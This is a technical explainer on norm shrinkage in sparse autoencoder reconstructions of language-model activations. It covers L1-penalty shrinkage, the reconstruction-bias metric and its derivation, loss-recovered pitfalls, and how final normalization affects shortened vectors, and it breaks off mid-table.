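# Norm shrinkage in sparse autoencoder reconstructions and its effect on a language model's output confidence

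## Sparse autoencoders, splicing and how a model's last vector becomes probabilities

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites one of a language model's internal vectors as a weighted sum of a few directions from a large learned dictionary. Interpretability researchers train SAEs in the hope that each direction stands for something a person can recognise, such as a sentiment or a type of surname. The reconstruction is never exact, so researchers test how much it loses by replacing the original vector with it as the model runs and measuring how much worse the model predicts text.

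Many of these reconstructions are known to be too short. The early standard method of training an SAE reduces the strength of every direction in the sum, a bias called shrinkage, so the reconstruction is shorter than the original vector. The effect of length on the output is unusual in these models because the last step before the output rescales the vector. Some of the damage could therefore be a change in the model's confidence, with its ranking of tokens mostly unchanged. Estimating how much requires knowing how a vector becomes a set of probabilities, what an SAE computes, and what people measure when they splice one into a model.

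### One token through a transformer

A language model splits text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and at each position gives every token in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers. Each layer has an attention sublayer, which brings in information from earlier tokens, and a multilayer perceptron (MLP) sublayer, which processes each position separately.

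The model starts by looking up a vector for the token, with anywhere from a few hundred to several thousand entries. From then on each sublayer computes an output and adds it to the running vector. Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda (2024), in *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits*, write layer $l$ as

$$x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} = x_{\text{pre}}^{(l)} + \sum_{h} \text{attn}^{(l,h)}, \qquad x_{\text{pre}}^{(l+1)} = x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)} + \text{MLP}^{(l)}\big(x_{\text{mid}}^{(l)}\big),$$

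where the sum runs over the layer's attention heads. The running vector is the residual stream. After the last layer it is simply the initial vector plus everything that every sublayer has added. (The Pythia models, which turn up often in SAE work, feed both sublayers the same input, but the additions work the same way.)

Then comes the final normalization, in one of two forms. Here they are side by side, much as *LEMON* (2023), a paper on enlarging trained models, gives them:

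$$\text{LayerNorm}(x) = \frac{x - \text{mean}(x)}{\sqrt{\text{Var}(x) + \epsilon}} \odot g + b, \qquad \text{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\sum_i x_i^2 + \epsilon}} \odot g.$$

$D$ is the number of entries, $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero, $\odot$ is entry-by-entry multiplication, and $g$ and $b$ are a learned gain and offset. The original transformer used LayerNorm. Zhang and Sennrich (2019), in *Root Mean Square Layer Normalization*, guessed that subtracting the mean was unnecessary and kept only the rescaling. Their version, RMSNorm, has largely replaced LayerNorm, and Sebastian Raschka lists Llama, Qwen, DeepSeek, GPT-OSS, Gemma and OLMo among the model families that use it. *Analysis of mean-field models arising from self-attention dynamics in transformer architectures* (2025) points out that RMSNorm projects the vector onto a sphere, up to the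 gains. This projection keeps the vector's direction but discards its original length.

Last, the model multiplies the normalized vector by the unembedding matrix, which has one row per vocabulary token. The result is one number per token, the logit. Not every direction in the residual stream moves the logits much, and some late neurons, known as entropy neurons, write along directions that add length while barely touching any logit directly. The softmax function turns the logits $z_i$ into probabilities:

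$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}.$$

### Confidence and loss in a three-token vocabulary

Suppose the vocabulary has only three tokens, with logits 2, 1 and 0. Softmax gives them probabilities of 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. The entropy of this distribution, $H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \ln p_i$, is 0.83 nats, the unit for entropy computed with natural logarithms. Lower entropy means higher output confidence. Entropy is zero when one token has probability 1 and reaches its maximum, $\ln 3 = 1.10$ nats, when all three tokens are equally likely.

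Temperature is a number that divides all the logits before the softmax. It changes how far apart the tokens' probabilities are without changing their ranking.

| Temperature | Probabilities | Entropy (nats) | Loss if the first token comes next | Loss if the third comes next |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.867, 0.117, 0.016 | 0.44 | 0.14 | 4.14 |
| 1 | 0.665, 0.245, 0.090 | 0.83 | 0.41 | 2.41 |
| 2 | 0.506, 0.307, 0.186 | 1.02 | 0.68 | 1.68 |

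The last two columns are the model's loss on a single prediction, the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the token that actually came. Averaged over a long text, this is the next-token cross-entropy,

$$\text{CE} = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{n=1}^{N} \ln p(t_{n+1} \mid t_{\le n}).$$

Higher confidence lowers the loss when the model's top-ranked token is the actual next token and raises it sharply when it is not. Whether a shift in confidence raises or lowers the average loss depends on how often the model is right.

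The Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, $\text{KL}(p\,\|\,q) = \sum_i p_i \ln (p_i/q_i)$, is the extra average loss from predicting with $q$ when the tokens follow $p$. It is zero when the two distributions are identical. If the tokens in the example follow the middle row of the table, predicting at temperature 2 adds 0.06 nats to the average loss, and predicting at temperature 0.5 adds 0.16.

### What an SAE computes

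An SAE takes a vector $x$ from some fixed place in the model. In the standard early design, which Rajamanoharan, Conmy and colleagues (2024), in *Improving Dictionary Learning with Gated Sparse Autoencoders*, use as their baseline, an encoder turns $x$ into a list of strengths and a decoder turns the strengths back into a vector:

$$f(x) = \text{ReLU}\big(W_{\text{enc}}(x - b_{\text{dec}}) + b_{\text{enc}}\big), \qquad \hat{x} = W_{\text{dec}} f(x) + b_{\text{dec}}.$$

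ReLU sets negative numbers to zero. Each entry of $f(x)$ is a latent, and each latent has a direction $d_i$, which is a column of $W_{\text{dec}}$. There are far more latents than entries in $x$. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) trained an SAE with 16 million latents on GPT-4 activations. Nearly all latents should be zero on any input, and the L0 is the average number that are nonzero.

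Training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}(x) = \|x - \hat{x}\|_2^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x).$$

The first term is the squared reconstruction error. The second is the L1 penalty, whose coefficient $\lambda$ sets how strongly training favors sparsity. An L1 norm sums absolute values, which here is just the sum of the latents' strengths because ReLU leaves no negative values. Counting active latents would be a more natural penalty, but a count does not change smoothly with the network's weights, so it gives gradient descent no useful gradient. The sum of strengths does provide one, but it penalizes how strong the active latents are as well as how many there are, which causes shrinkage.

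The penalty can also fall without the SAE becoming any sparser. Halving every strength and doubling the length of every decoder direction halves the penalty but leaves the reconstruction unchanged, and repeating this drives the penalty towards zero. The usual fix is to hold every $d_i$ at length 1 throughout training. *Jumping Ahead* (Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues, 2024) describes another fix, which multiplies each strength in the penalty by the length of its direction, so that rescaling no longer lowers the penalty. Either way, the strength counted in the penalty is the length of the vector that the latent contributes.

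A transcoder has the same parts as an SAE, but it approximates an MLP sublayer's computation instead of compressing a vector the model has already computed. It is trained to predict the sublayer's output from its input $x$, so the error term in its loss is $\|\text{MLP}(x) - \text{TC}(x)\|_2^2$, where $\text{TC}(x)$ is the transcoder's prediction. Dunefsky and colleagues trained their transcoders with the same L1 penalty, which also pushes strengths down.

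### Splicing and the loss gap

Splicing means replacing the original vector with its reconstruction at every token and running the rest of the model on the result. The three usual sites are the outputs of the attention heads, the output of the MLP and the residual stream after the MLP. In *Gemma Scope*, Lieberum, Rajamanoharan and colleagues (2024) trained SAEs at all three sites in every layer of two Gemma 2 models. McDougall, Conmy and colleagues (2025) kept the same sites for Gemma 3 in *Gemma Scope 2*. A transcoder replaces the MLP.

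The loss gap is the spliced model's cross-entropy minus the original model's on the same text. Lieberum and colleagues call it "delta LM loss", and *Massive Activations Confound Sparse Autoencoders* (Delisle and Tan, 2026) calls it "splice cost".

Lieberum and colleagues found consistently larger gaps for residual-stream SAEs than for attention or MLP SAEs, although the SAEs failed to reconstruct roughly the same share of variance at all three sites. They conjecture that a single sublayer's output is usually a small part of the residual stream, so even a large relative error in it is a small error in the total. The residual stream is also the only channel between earlier and later layers, so later layers cannot bypass an error in it.

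Gao and colleagues report the KL divergence between the original and spliced output distributions alongside the loss gap, as does *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024). The two usually move together, but KL compares the spliced model with the original, so any difference between their outputs raises it above zero. The loss gap compares both models' predictions with the text, so a change that improves the predictions shrinks the gap and can even make it negative. When Rajamanoharan and colleagues spliced an SAE into the attention site of layer 27 in Gemma-7B, the loss fell from 2.54 to 2.40. They traced this to their dataset, which was not identical to the one Google had used to train Gemma. On their text, replacing that attention output with its average also improved the predictions.

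### Why "loss recovered" hides large gaps

Many papers convert the loss gap into a percentage, the loss recovered:

$$1 - \frac{\text{CE}_{\text{spliced}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}{\text{CE}_{\text{zero}} - \text{CE}_{\text{original}}}.$$

$\text{CE}_{\text{zero}}$ is the loss after replacing the vector with zeros (zero ablation). A perfect reconstruction scores 100% and an SAE that always outputs zeros scores 0%. *SAEBench* (Karvonen, Rager and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark suite for SAEs, writes the fraction in a different but algebraically equivalent form.

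The denominator is a problem because zeroing the residual stream halfway through a model damages it so badly that almost anything looks good by comparison. The figures below are for some of the L1-trained SAEs that Rajamanoharan and colleagues fitted to Gemma-7B, whose unmodified loss was 2.54 nats.

| Site | L0 | Cost of zeroing (nats) | Loss gap (nats) | Loss recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Residual stream, layer 6 | 10.5 | 13.6 | 2.00 | 85.3% |
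| Residual stream, layer 13 | 14.3 | 27.8 | 0.90 | 96.8% |
| Residual stream, layer 20 | 10.4 | 17.0 | 1.39 | 91.9% |
| MLP output, layer 13 | 11.3 | 0.045 | 0.022 | 51.0% |
| Attention output, layer 13 | 22.6 | 0.014 | 0.006 | 60.8% |

The layer-13 residual SAE has the best score in the table, but its gap of 0.90 nats is about 160 times that of the attention SAE at the same layer. This gap corresponds to a drop from 7.9% to 3.2% in the typical probability (the geometric mean) that the model gives to the correct next token.

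This kind of baseline can be derived directly at layer 27, the last layer of Gemma-7B. If the final residual vector is all zeros, the normalization returns zeros, every logit is equal and the softmax output is uniform. Gemma's vocabulary has about 256,000 tokens, so the loss should be $\ln 256{,}000 = 12.45$ nats, which matches what Rajamanoharan and colleagues measured. Zeroing therefore raises the loss by 9.9 nats at that layer, and a reconstruction that raised it by a full nat would still score 90%. At layer 13, the same one-nat increase would score 96%.

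The zero-ablation baseline at layer 13 has a loss of 30.4 nats, about 18 nats worse than a uniform guess. A model's loss can be that high only if it confidently predicts wrong tokens, so a large part of the denominator at layer 13 comes from misplaced confidence. For a related reason, *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) substitutes the average vector of the batch instead of zeros. Zeros push the network into states it never reaches in normal use, which inflates the apparent damage.

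Gao and colleagues suggest a different measure, the amount of training compute needed to produce a model with the same loss as the spliced one. Their GPT-4 SAE scores 98.2% on loss recovered, but with it spliced in, GPT-4 predicts text about as well as a model trained with a tenth of the compute. The compute measure seems less misleading, though it requires a scaling curve for the model in question, which outsiders rarely have.

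Variance explained, the other common percentage, can be misleading in much the same way. Delisle and Tan trained SAEs on Qwen-2.5-7B that explain 99.96% of the variance in the activations. Nearly all of that variance lies along one direction, which is easy to reconstruct, and the SAEs leave 33% of the remaining variance unexplained.

### Two ways to lose the same amount

The plain loss gap in nats avoids the baseline problem, but it doesn't distinguish errors in confidence from errors in ranking. Suppose the text follows the frequencies of the earlier three-token example, 0.665, 0.245 and 0.090. If a faulty reconstruction doubles all the logits, which is the same as setting the temperature to 0.5, the ranking of the tokens stays intact, but the entropy falls from 0.83 to 0.44 nats and the average loss rises by 0.160 nats. If another reconstruction swaps the logits of the second and third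 tokens, the average loss rises by almost the same amount, 0.155 nats, but the entropy doesn't change and the error is in the order of those two tokens.

Trying to repair these two faults is the only way to tell them apart here. Dividing the logits by 2 undoes the first completely, but no temperature undoes the second. The two would be hard to distinguish on a loss curve, and KL doesn't help because in this example it equals the loss gap in both cases. Checking whether the top token survives, which *VASAE* (2026) reports separately from its loss figures, wouldn't be enough either, because the first token stays on top both times. A real SAE that leaves a gap of 0.9 nats presumably has both faults, but their proportions can't be determined from the gap alone.

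## Why reconstructions come out too short: derivation and measurements

An SAE's reconstruction can be shorter than the original vector for two reasons. The L1 penalty shortens it, which is called shrinkage. Even without a penalty, a reconstruction that misses part of a vector usually misses part of its length too. Both effects lower the norm ratio, which is the length of the reconstruction divided by the length of the original, so we can't tell from a norm ratio of 0.85 alone how much shrinkage there is.

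### What the penalty takes from one latent

Take an SAE with a single latent and no biases, and give it a vector that is exactly $a$ times the latent's direction. A strength of $a$ would reconstruct the vector perfectly. The training loss for a strength $z$ is

$$(a - z)^2 + \lambda z.$$

Its derivative, $-2(a - z) + \lambda$, is zero at

$$z = a - \frac{\lambda}{2}.$$

If $a$ is below $\lambda/2$, the best non-negative strength is zero. Some reduction always pays, because moving $z$ slightly below $a$ costs almost nothing in squared error while the penalty falls in direct proportion. The subtraction is the same for every strength, so weak latents lose the largest share. With $\lambda = 1$:

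| Strength that reconstructs exactly | Strength with the lowest loss | Share lost |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 4.5 | 10% |
| 1 | 0.5 | 50% |
| 0.6 | 0.1 | 83% |
| 0.4 | 0 | 100% |

In their paper on gated SAEs, Rajamanoharan and colleagues illustrate shrinkage with the second row. A ReLU encoder can perform this subtraction exactly by learning an encoder bias of $-\lambda/2$. The last row shows why the penalty is useful. In this design, the subtraction that causes shrinkage also produces sparsity, because it sets latents that contribute little to zero.

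Statisticians have known about this effect since the 1990s from the Lasso, a form of linear regression with an L1 penalty on its coefficients. Once the dictionary is fixed, finding the best strengths for an input is a Lasso problem, and the SAE's encoder has to approximate the solution in a single step. In *Addressing Feature Suppression in SAEs*, Wright and Sharkey (2024) point to a known remedy from regression, which is to use the Lasso to choose the variables and then refit their coefficients without the penalty.

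The refit is needed even if the choice of variables was perfect. The survey *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) notes that lower strengths can reduce the L1 loss when the set of active latents is already correct. Bal (2026) measured this in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, using a toy model that represents 32 known features in 8 dimensions. Bal kept each SAE's choice of active latents and re-optimised only their strengths. In an L1 SAE, the strengths rose by 22.5%, so they had been about 18% too low. In a TopK SAE, which has no penalty and keeps only the $k$ strongest latents, they changed by 0.05%.

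### Several latents and a decoder bias

If the active latents have perpendicular directions, the strength of each one falls by $\lambda/2$, independently of the others. Suppose $\lambda$ is 1 and reconstructing a vector exactly takes two latents with strengths of 5 and 0.6. The SAE returns 4.5 and 0.1. The length drops from 5.04 to 4.50, a norm ratio of 0.89, and the vector turns by 5.6 degrees because the weaker latent has nearly vanished. Stretching the reconstruction to the original vector's length would not correct its direction.

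Overlap between directions changes how much each latent shrinks. For two active latents whose directions have cosine similarity $c$, the same minimisation reduces each activation by $\lambda / (2 + 2c)$, which is $\lambda/3$ at $c = 0.5$ and $\lambda$ at $c = -0.5$. Overlap also has an indirect effect. According to *Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders*, features in language models are so strongly correlated that an L1 SAE needs a large $\lambda$ to suppress the near-duplicates, which increases the shrinkage of every latent that stays active.

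The decoder bias makes the shortening less uniform still. The penalty applies to the latents' contributions but not to the bias. Shrinkage therefore pulls the reconstruction towards the decoder bias, not towards zero. Take a bias of length 3 and one latent, again with $\lambda = 1$:

| Latent's direction relative to the bias | Strength needed | Original length | Reconstructed length | Norm ratio |
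|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same direction | 4 | 7 | 6.5 | 0.93 |
| Perpendicular | 4 | 5 | 4.61 | 0.92 |
| Opposite direction | 1 | 2 | 2.5 | 1.25 |

In the last case shrinkage makes the reconstruction longer than the original. A norm ratio averaged over many tokens can hide cases like this.

### Shortening without any penalty

Even without the penalty, a reconstruction can be too short if the SAE cannot express part of the original vector. Suppose the original vector is $(4, 3)$ and the only available direction is the first axis. The reconstruction with the smallest squared error is $(4, 0)$, which has length 4 instead of 5. The latent's strength is correct, and the missing length comes from the second component, which the SAE cannot express. Raising the strength to 5 would restore the length but increase the squared error from 9 to 10.

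Every practical SAE is in this position, because a limited number of active latents never captures the whole vector. Wright and Sharkey describe a related effect, regression dilution. An encoder's estimate of a latent's strength picks up interference from other directions, and this noise reduces the multiple of the estimate that minimises squared error. They expected the effect to be strongest for rare latents, since a larger part of a rare latent's activity is accidental.

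### Deriving the reconstruction bias

Rajamanoharan and colleagues wanted a measure that picks up shrinkage and ignores the length lost to missing components. Their reconstruction bias $\gamma$ is the number by which all reconstructions should be divided to minimise the squared error:

$$\gamma = \arg\min_{\gamma'} \; \mathbb{E}\left[\left\|\frac{\hat{x}}{\gamma'} - x\right\|_2^2\right].$$

Writing $s$ for $1/\gamma'$ and expanding the square gives

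$$s^2\, \mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2 - 2s\, \mathbb{E}[\hat{x} \cdot x] + \mathbb{E}\|x\|^2.$$

This is a quadratic in $s$ with its minimum at $s = \mathbb{E}[\hat{x} \cdot x] / \mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2$, so

$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}[\hat{x} \cdot x]} = \frac{2\,\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2 + \mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\|\hat{x} - x\|^2}.$$

The second form replaces the dot product, which training code rarely logs, with the two mean squared lengths and the reconstruction error.

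The earlier examples have the expected values of $\gamma$. The latent that returns 0.5 for 1 has $\gamma = 0.25/0.5 = 0.5$. The penalty-free reconstruction of $(4, 3)$ as $(4, 0)$ has $\gamma = 16/16 = 1$, although it is 20% too short.

Setting $\gamma = 1$ in the second form and rearranging gives an identity that Rajamanoharan and colleagues put in a footnote:

$$\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2 = \mathbb{E}\|x\|^2 - \mathbb{E}\|\hat{x} - x\|^2.$$

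An unbiased SAE whose squared error is 20% of the mean squared length therefore has a root-mean-square norm ratio of $\sqrt{0.8}$, or about 0.89, so its reconstructions are about 11% too short even without shrinkage.

For any SAE, biased or not, the same quantities split the norm ratio into two factors:

$$\sqrt{\frac{\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}} = \gamma \times \frac{\mathbb{E}[\hat{x} \cdot x]}{\sqrt{\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2\;\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2}}.$$

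The last fraction is a cosine similarity between reconstructions and originals, computed over the whole dataset, so longer vectors count for more. It falls as the SAE misses more of the vector. So if an imperfect SAE has a norm ratio of 1, its $\gamma$ must be above 1, meaning its reconstructions are too long to minimize squared error.

The penalty's contribution to $\gamma$ has an exact form as well. At the end of training, no small change to the SAE should lower the loss. One possible change is to scale all the latent strengths together, and another is to shift the decoder bias while the encoder bias compensates. Setting the derivatives for both to zero gives $\mathbb{E}[\hat{x} \cdot (x - \hat{x})] = \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i f_i$, and therefore

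$$\gamma = \frac{\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2}{\mathbb{E}\|\hat{x}\|^2 + \frac{\lambda}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\sum_i f_i}.$$

With $\lambda = 0$ the formula gives 1, however poor the reconstruction. With a penalty it gives a value below 1, and the gap depends on the size of the penalty term relative to the reconstructions' squared length. Real training runs stop short of the exact minimum, so the formula is only approximate for them. It fits what Rajamanoharan and colleagues observed on a one-layer model and on Pythia-2.8B. As they raised $\lambda$, $\gamma$ fell further below 1, but it stayed close to 1 for gated SAEs, which do not apply the penalty to the strengths.

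### The correction to the formula

The first version of the gated SAE paper gave a wrong formula for $\gamma$. Sam Marks found the mistake by trying a one-dimensional case with an original of 1 and a reconstruction of 1/2. In that case $\gamma$ should be 0.5, but the formula gave $1/\sqrt{3}$, about 0.58. The derivation relied on a relation that holds for the error after the best rescaling, but it used the error before rescaling.

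With that substitution, the faulty formula returns $\sqrt{\gamma/(2-\gamma)}$ instead of $\gamma$. The two are equal at $\gamma = 1$ and close for values near it. A true value of 0.9 comes out as 0.905, and 0.8 as 0.816. The authors corrected the equations and redrew their graph, and the comparison between designs did not change. They thank Marks in the current version.

As a replacement, Marks first suggested the average of $\hat{x} \cdot x/\|x\|^2$ over all inputs, and one of the paper's authors amended this to $\mathbb{E}[\hat{x} \cdot x]/\mathbb{E}\|x\|^2$. Both versions also give 0.5 in the one-dimensional case, but they instead measure which multiple of the original comes closest to the reconstruction. For the unbiased SAE with 20% of the squared length missing, the amended version gives 0.8, which would indicate shrinkage where there is none. Marks also noted that when two vectors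 of equal length point in slightly different directions, shortening either one brings it closer to the other, and wondered whether the usual measures of shrinkage were capturing anything real. The corrected $\gamma$ avoids the problem because it rescales the reconstruction, and a least-squares reconstruction already has the best length for its direction.

### Norm ratios on Pythia-70m

Wright and Sharkey published their measurements in February 2024, before $\gamma$ was introduced. They trained an L1 SAE with 2,048 latents on the residual stream after each of the six layers of Pythia-70m, a small model whose vectors have $D = 512$ entries. They averaged the squared error over those entries, which changes the subtraction from $\lambda/2$ to $\lambda D/2$. By this formula, their coefficient of 0.002 subtracts about 0.5 from every latent.

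The fourth column below shows the ratio after retraining the decoder without the penalty and keeping the encoder fixed. If the retrained SAE has a $\gamma$ near 1, dividing the third column by the fourth gives a rough $\gamma$ for the original SAE.

| Layer | L0 | Norm ratio | Norm ratio without the penalty | Implied γ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 13.3 | 0.887 | 0.977 | 0.91 |
| 2 | 16.8 | 0.868 | 0.948 | 0.92 |
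| 3 | 45.5 | 0.845 | 0.931 | 0.91 |
| 4 | 38.5 | 0.861 | 0.923 | 0.93 |
| 5 | 49.8 | 0.868 | 0.929 | 0.93 |
| 6 | 80.7 | 0.995 | 1.001 | 0.99 |

In the first five layers, the reconstructions were 11% to 16% too short with the penalty and 2% to 8% too short without it. Wright and Sharkey suspected that the remaining shortfall came from features missing in the encoder, as the identity for an unbiased SAE would predict. If so, missing features account for about a fifth of the total shortfall in layer 1, around 40% in layers 2 and 3, and slightly more than half in layers 4 and 5.

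These shares are rough because retraining also rotated the decoder's directions a little, which should have improved the cosine similarity. The implied values of $\gamma$ are therefore probably slightly low, and the penalty's share slightly high. Even so, a norm ratio of 0.86 in layer 4 seems to correspond to a shrinkage of about 7%, half of the 14% shortfall in norm.

The layer-6 figures seem to conflict with the identity, since an imperfect SAE with $\gamma = 1$ should have a ratio below 1, and this SAE had the largest squared error of the six. The likely explanation is that Wright and Sharkey averaged the per-token ratios, which gives short vectors as much weight as long ones. Suppose two vectors have lengths 1 and 10 and their reconstructions have lengths 1.2 and 9.5. The average ratio is 1.08, but the ratio of the root-mean-square lengths is 0.95. A decoder bias that lengthens the shortest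 vectors could produce this pattern, but nobody seems to have checked whether it does in layer 6.

Their data also allow a test of the one-latent formula. If the penalty subtracts a constant, weak latents should need the largest multiplication to recover, but all latents should need about the same amount added back. This was mostly true in layer 5, where the required multiplication depended strongly on a latent's strength and the required addition depended on it much less.

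The most suppressed latents were both weak and frequently active, although the formula doesn't include how often a latent is active. Regression dilution would predict the opposite relationship with frequency, but retraining the decoder can't reveal dilution, which arises in the encoder. Interactions between overlapping latents, which the derivation leaves out, may explain why frequency mattered.

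### The reconstruction bias in board-game models

The other early figures come from small transformers trained on game transcripts. Karvonen, Wright and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Progress in Dictionary Learning for Language Model Interpretability*, trained more than 500 SAEs each for a chess model and an Othello model. The models have the same architecture, and all the SAEs read the residual stream after the sixth layer. $\gamma$ was about 0.98 for chess and about 0.80 for Othello. Karvonen and colleagues suggest that the difference may come from the models or the data. The chess model learned from games between people, and the Othello model from random legal moves.

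It is hard to tell how much of this shrinkage comes from L1 training, because the two round figures are given by game and not by SAE design. The suite includes standard SAEs, gated SAEs, and SAEs whose penalty changes shape during training, and the last two shrink less than the first.

The standard SAEs in the suite also minimise the plain length of the error, not its square, so the subtraction follows a different rule. If $r$ is the length of the error that the latent in question can't affect, minimising $\sqrt{(a - z)^2 + r^2} + \lambda z$ for $\lambda$ below 1 gives

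$$z = a - \frac{\lambda r}{\sqrt{1 - \lambda^2}},$$

or zero if that is negative. With this loss, a latent loses more when the rest of the reconstruction is worse, and it loses nothing when the rest is perfect. A difference in overall reconstruction quality between the two games could therefore produce a difference in $\gamma$ even at the same $\lambda$. That is a guess, but it is a reason not to compare 0.80 directly with values from SAEs trained on squared error.

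### Measurements from 2025 and 2026

Researchers have since adopted $\gamma$ as a routine diagnostic. SAEBench (Karvonen and colleagues) computes it alongside L0 and KL divergence, though $\gamma$ isn't one of the eight metrics the benchmark uses to compare designs. In *Resurrecting the Salmon*, O'Neill, Jayasekara and Kirkby (2025) use the same definition to measure shrinkage in SAEs they trained on medical text.

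*Feature Starvation as Geometric Instability in Sparse Autoencoders* (2026) gives more informative numbers. It also uses Pythia-70m, but with larger SAEs of 4,096 latents on layer 3. It reports a length ratio based on the sum of the absolute entries of each vector, whereas Wright and Sharkey used ordinary length. The two ratios should be close for vectors whose entries have a similar spread.

At an L0 of 128, their penalty-free TopK SAE explained 90.4% of the variance and had a ratio of 0.954. Missing components alone would give a ratio of $\sqrt{0.904} \approx 0.951$, so they account for essentially the whole shortfall, and the implied $\gamma$ is 1.00. The paper's own design, the adaptive elastic net SAE, keeps a penalty but weakens it for latents that are often active, and adds a small penalty on squared strengths. It explained 85.4% of the variance and had a ratio of 0.876. Missing components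 alone would give 0.924, so the implied $\gamma$ is about 0.95, and some shrinkage seems to remain even though the design was meant to remove it.

Both calculations treat unexplained variance as if it were missing squared length. These quantities differ when the activations have a large average vector, because variance leaves the average out. The same paper includes an extreme case, a synthetic dataset in which all the features share a common direction. A TopK SAE explained only 47% of the variance there, but its length ratio was 0.996. The dataset's construction implies that the average vector holds about 99% of the squared length. The SAE therefore missed only about half of the remaining 1%, which gives an expected ratio of 0.997.

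For plain L1 SAEs on Pythia-70m, the paper reports a loss of up to about 25% of the magnitude at an L0 of about 22, and attributes it to shrinkage. Its TopK results suggest a smaller role for the L1 penalty. TopK explained 68% of the variance with 16 active latents and 76% with 32. By the same square-root rule, reconstructions from a penalty-free SAE at these sparsities would be 13% to 18% too short. More than half of the 25% would then come from using so few latents, and removing the penalty wouldn't recover it.

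## What the final normalization does to a shortened vector

The final normalization divides the last residual vector by its length before the model multiplies it by the unembedding matrix. Shortening the vector therefore changes the output only if some parts of the vector shrink by a larger proportion than others, and the output can then become either less or more confident. Without the normalization, a shorter vector would produce smaller logits and so a flatter, less confident distribution.

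### One divisor for every component

The last residual vector is a sum, $x = \sum_i c_i$, of the token's initial vector and the outputs of all the sublayers. Most of the normalization acts linearly on this sum. Baroni, Schaeffer and colleagues (2025), in *Transformers Don't Need LayerNorm at Inference Time*, point out that one can fold the mean subtraction, the gain and the offset into the neighbouring weights. The division can't go the same way, because the divisor depends on the whole vector. With the gain folded into the unembedding, and leaving out $\epsilon$ and LayerNorm's offset, the logit of token $t$ is

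$$z_t = \sum_i \frac{u_t \cdot c_i}{S}, \qquad S = \frac{\|x\|}{\sqrt{D}},$$

where $u_t$ is the token's row of the unembedding matrix. Each component has its own numerator, but they all share $S$. Shortening one component reduces its numerator and usually reduces $S$ as well, which raises every contribution to every logit.

Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, worked out the net result for a change to a single component. Its direct effect is its contribution to a logit at the original divisor. If the change alters the direct effect by $\Delta\text{DE}$ and moves the divisor from $S$ to $S'$, the logit changes by

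$$\Delta z = \left(\frac{S}{S'} - 1\right) z + \frac{S}{S'}\,\Delta\text{DE}.$$

The first term is the amplification of the existing logit, and the second is the component's own loss. Interpretability researchers often ignore the first term by treating $S$ as fixed. This is a poor approximation in GPT-2 small, where Baroni and colleagues found that its errors in the direct effects of attention heads were 49% of those effects' average size.

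Most of the examples below use perpendicular parts and a shortening factor of 0.85. The lengths of perpendicular parts combine by the Pythagorean theorem, and 0.85 is close to what Wright and Sharkey measured in the middle layers of Pythia-70m.

### Shortening the whole last vector

Suppose an SAE sits after the last layer and returns $\alpha x$, the correct vector $x$ shortened to a fraction $\alpha$ of its length. Only the final normalization and the unembedding follow (plus a cap on the logits in Gemma 2), as Tanyel and Ayvaz (2026) note in *Whose Effect Is It?*, a study of interventions on internal vectors. Since $\text{RMS}(\alpha x) = \alpha\,\text{RMS}(x)$, $\alpha$ cancels in the normalization and the logits stay the same. Zhang and Sennrich used this property to show that rescaling the input to RMSNorm doesn't change its output, and Ba, Kiros and Hinton (2016) had already shown the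 same for LayerNorm in *Layer Normalization*.

The constant $\epsilon$ keeps the cancellation from being perfect. If the entries of $x$ have mean square $m$, the shortening multiplies the normalized vector by

$$\alpha\sqrt{\frac{m + \epsilon}{\alpha^2 m + \epsilon}}.$$

With $m = 1$, $\alpha = 0.85$ and the common setting $\epsilon = 10^{-5}$, the logits fall by about two parts in a million. They would fall by 1.7% if $m$ were $10^{-4}$, but residual vectors late in a model are much too long for $m$ to be that small. *Size Doesn't Matter* (Naihin and Stambler, 2026) gives an average length of about 407 at layer 27 of Qwen3-8B. Vectors in that model have 4,096 entries, so $m$ is around 40.

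Uniform shrinkage in a last-layer SAE therefore doesn't harm the output, no matter how small $\gamma$ gets. But the L1 penalty shrinks weak latents by the largest proportion and doesn't shrink the decoder bias, and the normalization can't undo this uneven shrinkage.

### Shortening a vector midway through the model

If the SAE shortens the residual stream in the middle of the network, the next sublayer still gets exactly the same input and produces exactly the same output. This is because each later sublayer has its own normalization, which makes its input $x/\|x\|$ up to the gain, as Naihin and Stambler write it. This holds for attention too, even if the SAE shortens different tokens' vectors by different factors, because the model normalizes each token's vector separately. However, the sublayer then adds its output to a shorter stream.

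Take a stream of length 10 and a perpendicular later addition of length 5. Their sum has length 11.18, of which the addition makes up a share of $5/11.18 = 0.447$. If the SAE shortens the stream to 8.5, the sum has length 9.86 and the addition's share rises to 0.507, while the earlier part's share falls from 0.894 to 0.862. (The shares are cosines, so they don't add up to 1.) Contributions to the logits change in the same proportions. For an earlier part of length $a$ and a later part of length $b$, the multipliers are

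$$k_{\text{later}} = \sqrt{\frac{a^2 + b^2}{\alpha^2 a^2 + b^2}}, \qquad k_{\text{earlier}} = \alpha\, k_{\text{later}}.$$

Here are the results for an earlier part of length 10 and $\alpha = 0.85$:

| Length of later additions | Later contributions multiplied by | Earlier contributions multiplied by | Turn of the final vector |
|---|---|---|---|
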